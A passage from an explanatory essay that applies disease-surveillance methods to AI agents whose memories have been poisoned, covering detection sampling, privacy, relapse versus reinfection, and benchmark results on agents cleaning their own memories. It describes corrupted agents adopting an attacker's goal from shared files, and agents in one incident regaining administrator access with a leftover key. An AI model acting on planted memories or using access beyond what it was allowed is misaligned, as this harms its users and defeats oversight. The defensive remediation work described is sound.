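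The July and August accounts both describe monitors that read agents' reasoning and actions, and neither mentions scanning stored memories. In OpenAI's case, the random panel, sentinel agents, memory copies and contact tracing should therefore be treated as proposals rather than existing practice. Anthropic's Clio and Microsoft's search for memory-planting links exist, but Clio finds patterns of use and Microsoft's search counts attempted attacks, so neither estimates how many agents are carriers.

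Outside evaluations may soon give a better idea of how well existing monitors work. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire would independently evaluate its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring. Assessors could test the monitoring by planting known false memories in contained test agents, without telling the monitoring team, and counting how many the team finds.

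### Is it worth the cost?

Computing for a modest programme costs little. Suppose a model can scan a memory store for one cent and read a conversation for a tenth of a cent. Scanning 1,000 stores a day would cost $10, and reading 100,000 conversations a day would cost $100. If a person needed 15 minutes to investigate each false alarm, the ten from the scan would take 2.5 hours a day and the 100 from the conversations would take 25 hours. The second automated test would reduce these daily totals to about two minutes and 15 minutes.

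However, earlier warning soon becomes expensive. Doubling the sample halves the number of carriers at first detection, but this gives only about one more week of warning, the time carriers take to double in number. Checking 10,000 stores a day instead of 1,000 would reduce the average from 111 carriers to 11 and give 23 more days of warning, at ten times the price. Whether that is worthwhile depends on what the agents can do. A lab may be able to tolerate 100 carriers if its agents only draft text, but even one may be too many if they can make payments.

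Engineering time is probably the larger expense. Provenance records have to survive every rewrite of the memory, so the lab would have to change the memory system. A lab with limited staff could reasonably start with a random panel and saved copies, which need only read access to the memory stores.

### Privacy

Surveillance of memories is intrusive even when machines do most of the reading. The objection is strongest for designs that scan the same people's notes repeatedly, as a random panel would every month. With the second test, staff would need to open only about three clean stores a month from a panel of 30,000, though the owners of those stores might still mind very much. Under the conversation design, staff would need to open about 30 harmless conversations a month.

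Letting people opt out is fair, but it leaves another group out of the estimate, so the lab should record how many refuse. Asking for volunteers would be worse, since people who volunteer for a security study may be more careful about what their agents read.

Saved copies conflict with a user's right to delete. If someone removes a memory, the lab shouldn't keep a copy for months just because it might be useful later. The lab could ask to keep a fingerprint instead, a short code calculated from the entry that can reveal an exact match with a known payload. Rewritten versions of the payload would have different codes, so fingerprints would miss some compromises that full copies might reveal.

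Contact tracing reveals who shares files with whom, which can be as sensitive as the files themselves. Most tracing needs only identifiers and dates, not text. A lab could keep those records locked until it confirms a case, then open only the ones for files and agents connected to that case. Sentinels and screening public web pages avoid most of these privacy problems, so a lab could expand them first while it works out with its users what other surveillance they will accept.

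## How can a lab tell that a clean-up has worked?

Suppose a lab deletes the false preference from the invoice agent's memory, and a month later the agent sends another invoice to the false address. If the clean-up left some of the corrupted state behind, this is a relapse, and the lab has to clean the agent more thoroughly. But the agent may have picked up the preference again from a shared file. This is a reinfection, and more thorough cleaning won't help until someone finds the file.

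### Relapse or reinfection?

When Ebola broke out in Guinea in 2021, the virus's genome was almost identical to that of the 2014–16 epidemic, so the virus had probably persisted in a survivor for years rather than newly coming from an animal. A lab can similarly compare the text of memory entries to help tell whether a compromise survived a clean-up or was introduced again. It also has other evidence that doctors lack.

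| Evidence | After a relapse | After a reinfection |
|---|---|---|
| First copy of the memory saved after the clean-up | Already contains the false entry | Is clean |
| Source of the new entry | An older entry, a summary or the agent's own backup | A file or message that the agent read after the clean-up |
| Cleaned copy of the agent, kept in isolation | Becomes corrupt again | Stays clean |
| Agents that read the same files but were never carriers | Stay clean | Also become carriers |

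The isolated copy gives the most direct evidence, if the lab runs it long enough for the memory system to rewrite its notes a few times. A clean scan right after the clean-up is weaker evidence, because a scan with 90% sensitivity misses one corrupted store in ten. If the agent once copied the false preference into a template and reads it back after the clean-up, the new entry will match the wording of the old one, so a reinfection can look like an entry that the clean-up missed.

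A lab can also use the last row to estimate how common relapses and reinfections are. Suppose that 60 of 1,000 cleaned agents are carriers again after a month, compared with 20 of 1,000 agents that read the same files but had never been carriers. About 20 of the 60 would then be reinfections and 40 would be relapses. The true number of relapses is probably somewhat lower, because the cleaned agents have already accepted this false memory once and the others may be harder to corrupt.

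### How well do agents clean their own memories?

The easiest way to clean up an agent's memory is to ask the agent to do it. In July 2026, Chen, Xie and colleagues tested this in *MEMSECBENCH* with 310 cases on each of 24 set-ups, which combined two agent frameworks, four memory systems and three models. The agent first encountered false content during an ordinary task, and stored it in 84.2% of cases on average. The researchers then copied each poisoned memory, and used one copy to test whether the agent would act on the false entry and another to test the clean-up.

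The agent received the same clean-up request in every case. It had to compare its memories with trusted documents in its workspace, correct or delete anything unsafe, and keep the rest, without being told what was wrong. A language model then compared the memory store before and after the clean-up, ignoring the agent's own account of what it had deleted. Rewriting the false entry or marking it invalid counted as removal, but making it rank lower in searches did not.

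| Result | Share of poisoned cases |
|---|---|
| False memory gone, all required legitimate memories kept | 56.1% |
| False memory gone, at least one legitimate memory lost | 30.2% |
| False memory still there, all legitimate memories kept | 6.4% |
| False memory still there, at least one legitimate memory lost | 7.3% |

The agents removed the false memory in 86.3% of cases, but often deleted something useful along with it. Full success ranged from 21.2% to 93.3% across the set-ups. With GPT-5.5 and the A-MEM memory system, it was 93.3% in the OpenClaw framework but only 24.0% in the other, Hermes. A lab therefore has to test its own combination of model, memory system and framework. Resistance to attack is a poor guide to how easy a system is to clean. When Chen and colleagues replaced OpenClaw's own memory with A-MEM on DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the attack's overall success rate fell only from 59.0%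 to 56.5%, but the rate of successful clean-ups rose from 46.3% to 87.6%.

The figures are less exact than they look. The judging model's labels matched those of two human annotators on about 91% of the records they checked, so its errors could be nearly as common as failed removals. The model was also given only the visible contents of each store, so a deleted entry could survive undetected in a cache. The test conditions were fairly easy too, because the clean-up came soon after the poisoning and documents that contradicted the false memory were available.

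If the 86.3% applied to the fleet example, cleaning 1,000 carriers would leave 137. At 10% growth a day, there would be 1,000 again after three weeks. More than 300 users would also have lost at least one memory they wanted to keep. A second pass would leave about 19 carriers if failures were random, but still 137 if agents failed to recognise the same entries each time.

Restoring a copy saved before the corruption is more reliable, but it removes everything the agent has learned since. The invoice agent, whose compromise went unnoticed for 45 days, would lose at least 45 days of notes.

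### Why a clean memory does not stay clean

Resetting an assistant's memory leaves the files it has already written in place. In *Share-Borne AI Virus*, an assistant wrote a file at step 5 that kept corrupting readers for 41 time steps. Fourteen other assistants took on the attacker's goal directly from the file and passed that goal on to eight more. Resetting the first assistant's memory at step 6 would have changed none of this, since the readers needed only the file.

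*Share-Borne AI Virus* argues that resetting memory cannot end such an outbreak, though the researchers did not test any resets. Their measurements make the argument plausible, because most clean assistants that read a corrupted file adopted its goal, and a freshly reset assistant is much like a clean one. But some assistants resist repeatedly, including one on GPT-5.6 Luna that read six corrupted versions without adopting the goal.

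Faster resets reduce the number of carriers but can't bring it to zero. Suppose the agents in one office each open a corrupted template every 20 days on average and adopt its contents 75% of the time. If the lab cleans each carrier after ten days on average, 27% of the agents will be carriers at any moment, by the formula for prevalence given at the start. Cleaning them after one day lowers this to 3.6%. Withdrawing the template would stop the new cases.

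### Closing every route back

Matsuoka argues that replacing the model does not end an incident like this. His list of what to inspect and rebuild covers adapters, chat templates, startup prompts, identity files, skills, plugins, tool descriptions, hooks (commands that run automatically at set moments), memories, summaries, search indexes, stored experience and policy settings. The lab has to rebuild each of these from a source that the agents could not have altered.

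The order of the work also matters. Matsuoka would first revoke the agents' credentials, turn off automatic forwarding and synchronisation, make shared storage read-only and isolate the affected machines. These steps help even before anyone knows where the corruption is. Investigators then save the logs and record the exact version of every component before they rebuild anything. They restore network access and messaging last, and do so gradually.

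| Route back | How the corruption returns | What closes the route |
|---|---|---|
| Backups | The lab restores a copy made after the corruption | Rebuilding memories from records of known origin |
| Synchronisation | Another device uploads the old memory | Keeping synchronisation off until every copy is clean |
| Other agents | An undiscovered carrier writes to a cleaned agent | Isolating the group and cleaning it together |
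| Shared files | A cleaned agent reads an old template | Quarantining files that carriers wrote |
| Skills and startup hooks | The corrupted component runs again at the next start | Reinstalling from a fixed list of approved versions |
| Credentials | Someone uses an old key to alter the store | Replacing every key that the agents could reach |

Some of these routes have already appeared in real incidents. In the July incident, later agents regained administrator access with a key that earlier ones had left behind. Matsuoka also describes Mini Shai-Hulud, malicious code found in about 323 software packages in May 2026. It added startup hooks to the settings of coding agents and editors, then looked for other projects to copy them into. Clearing an agent's conversations would have left the hooks in place, although this was ordinary malware rather than text spreading through a model.

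If the lab has a 95% chance of closing each of the six routes, independently of the others, there is still a 26% chance that at least one remains open.

Matsuoka points out that a control outside the agent can block a harmful action whichever route the corruption took. A payment system that refuses unknown addresses would protect the invoice agent's owner even if the clean-up failed, but the agent would still be a carrier.

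### Showing that few carriers remain

Countries that want to sell cattle again after an epidemic have to show that the disease is gone, and veterinarians have a standard method for this. Meletis, Conrady and colleagues (2024), in *Review state-of-the-art of output-based methodological approaches*, describe the task as "quantifying the evidence of absence from the absence of evidence". The authorities choose a low prevalence, called the design prevalence, and calculate how likely their survey would be to find a case if the disease were present at that level. If p is the design prevalence, Se the test's sensitivity and n the number of animals tested, that probability is

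1 − (1 − p × Se)ⁿ

Suppose that the design prevalence among agents is 0.1% and the scan has 90% sensitivity. A lab must then scan 3,327 random memory stores to have a 95% probability of detecting at least one compromised store at that prevalence, and all of them must test clean.

The European Food Safety Authority's *Lumpy skin disease epidemiological report IV* uses the same formula to calculate sample size. With a design prevalence of 3.5% of herds and a test sensitivity of 80%, the authorities need to sample 106 herds. Early field results from Bulgaria put the sensitivity at only 59%, which would have required 144 herds. A lab that overestimates its scan's sensitivity would also stop testing too early.

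The method normally assumes that a survey raises no false alarms, because vets investigate every positive result until they confirm or dismiss it. With 99% specificity, the lab would have to clear about 33 false alarms among its 3,300 stores. If it used the automated second test described earlier, which misses 5% of real cases, it would need about 3,500 stores to compensate. Without any follow-up, it would have to distinguish a flagged share of 1.09% from the 1% expected in a clean fleet. That would take about 140,000 stores, even if the lab knew the scan's specificity exactly.

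Clustering also increases the number of stores the lab needs to test. *Sample Size Estimation in Veterinary Epidemiologic Research* (Stevenson, 2021) recommends multiplying the sample size by the design effect described earlier. If the lab tests ten agents in each organisation and the intracluster correlation is 0.2, the design effect is 2.8 and the lab needs about 9,300 stores.

### Why the sample can't show zero

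Like the rule of three, this method gives only an upper limit, here the design prevalence of 0.1%. In the fleet of one million agents, that is 1,000 carriers. If 100 carriers were left, a sample of 3,300 agents would miss all of them 74% of the time. If only one were left, the sample would miss it 99.7% of the time.

Scanning the whole fleet would not prove that the clean-up has worked either, because a scan with 90% sensitivity has a one in ten chance of missing the last carrier. Meletis and colleagues conclude that absolute proof would require a perfect test of every individual, which is impossible in practice.

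A lab can learn more from its sample by choosing agents that are more likely to be carriers. *Risk-Targeted Selection of Agricultural Holdings for Post-Epidemic Surveillance* describes how vets usually test around affected farms after an epidemic, within 10 kilometres for foot-and-mouth disease in the United Kingdom. A lab can similarly test agents that shared files with known carriers. If these contacts make up a tenth of the fleet and are ten times as likely as other agents to be carriers, about 630 clean stores among them give as much confidence as 3,300 random ones. But if the contacts are no more likely than other agents to be carriers, 630 clean stores give only 43% confidence.

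A lab's confidence after a clean sample should also depend on how likely it thought success was beforehand. *Serosurveillance and participatory disease surveillance of Peste des Petits Ruminants (PPR)*, a study of a viral disease of sheep and goats in Georgia and Armenia, used Bayes' theorem to combine prior belief with sample results. The simplest version assumes that the fleet is either free of carriers or has at least the design prevalence. A lab that gave its clean-up a 50% chance of success would then be 95% sure after the clean sample that no carriers remained, and a lab that gave it a 10% chance would be only 69% sure. This version makes the lab overconfident because it ignores the possibility that carriers remain at a lower prevalence.

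Confidence also declines over time, because the corruption may return from outside. Meletis and colleagues describe how to reduce the estimate in each period by the chance of reintroduction. If that chance is 5% a week and the lab stops testing when it is 95% sure the agents are clean, it will be about 49% sure three months later. The 5% is hard to choose, since reintroductions are usually too rare to measure.

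### Waiting for missed carriers to activate

A lab can wait for carriers to show signs of compromise instead of searching for them. The World Health Organization does this with Ebola, declaring an outbreak over after 42 days without a new case, twice the longest usual incubation period. Corrupted memories have no known longest silent period, so the length of the wait depends on the assumed distribution of silent periods.

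If carriers activate at a constant rate, with a mean delay of 30 days, a missed carrier has a 5% chance of staying silent for 90 days. The table compares this with the long-tailed distributions described earlier and with a fleet in which half of the carriers never activate.

| Silent periods | Silent after 90 days | Silent after 90 more days | Wait needed to reach 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same rate for all carriers | 5% | 5% | 90 days |
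| Rates vary, k = 2 | 16% | 39% | 208 days |
| Rates vary more, k = 1 | 25% | 57% | 570 days |
| Half never activate | 52% | 95% | Never |

The third column is for carriers that had already been silent for 90 days when the wait began. A clean-up prompted by misbehaviour is most likely to miss these carriers, and their past silence suggests that they are slow.

These figures assume that the lab notices every activation. If it reads only 1% of conversations and detects 90% of the activations in them, it will catch an average of 0.027 activations per missed carrier in 90 days. If it catches none, the rule of three still gives an upper limit of about 111 missed carriers at 95% confidence, even if all of them activate at the same constant rate.

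Counting conversations is also better than counting days. A typical agent in the fleet has 900 conversations in 90 days, but one used once a day takes two and a half years to reach that number. The lab could instead give an isolated copy of each cleaned agent 900 ordinary tasks, which would take much less time. Like the challenge tests described earlier, this would miss memories with rarer triggers.

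### A stopping rule

Sampling and waiting miss different things. Suppose the clean-up leaves 137 of the 1,000 carriers, and the lab then scans every former carrier and catches 90% of the 137, leaving 14. The table compares a random sample of 3,500 stores, including the second test, with 90 days of watching every conversation, assuming that the monitor misses nothing and the carriers don't spread.

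| What remains in the fleet | Chance that the sample finds nothing | Chance of 90 quiet days |
|---|---|---|
| 14 carriers with the usual activation rate | 96% | Practically zero |
| 2,000 carriers whose trigger has not come | 0.2% | 100% |
| 14 carriers whose trigger has not come | 96% | 100% |

Random sampling finds a large group of carriers that could stay dormant indefinitely, but it would almost certainly miss a few active ones, which the lab can find by waiting. Both methods can miss a few dormant carriers, so the lab should also scan every former carrier and its close contacts.

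A reasonable rule would let the lab end its emergency measures when all of the following are true:

1. The lab has rebuilt the state of every known carrier and closed every route back, and isolated copies of cleaned agents have stayed clean through restarts and memory rewrites.
2. Scans of all former carriers, their close contacts and about 3,500 random stores have found no confirmed corruption.
3. The fleet has then gone 208 days without a confirmed activation, or longer if the lab's own cases suggest a longer tail than k = 2.
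4. A second random sample of the same size, taken at the end of the wait, is also clean.

The second sample is worth taking because any remaining carriers may have spread the corruption in the meantime. If ten carriers remained and their number grew by 10% a day, there would be 1,000 after 48 days, enough for the sample to have a 95% chance of finding one. Vets also time their surveys to allow for spread. The lumpy skin disease report recommends testing at the end of the season when the insects that carry the virus are active, because an infection would have had the most time to spread by then.

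The 208-day wait is a judgement, and a lab whose agents can only draft text might reasonably accept 90 days. A lab should choose the length before the wait begins, because the pressure to resume normal work will grow every week. Any confirmed carrier restarts the count. If the new case is a relapse, the lab has to repeat the cleaning with a better method, and if it is a reinfection, the lab has to find the route it left open.
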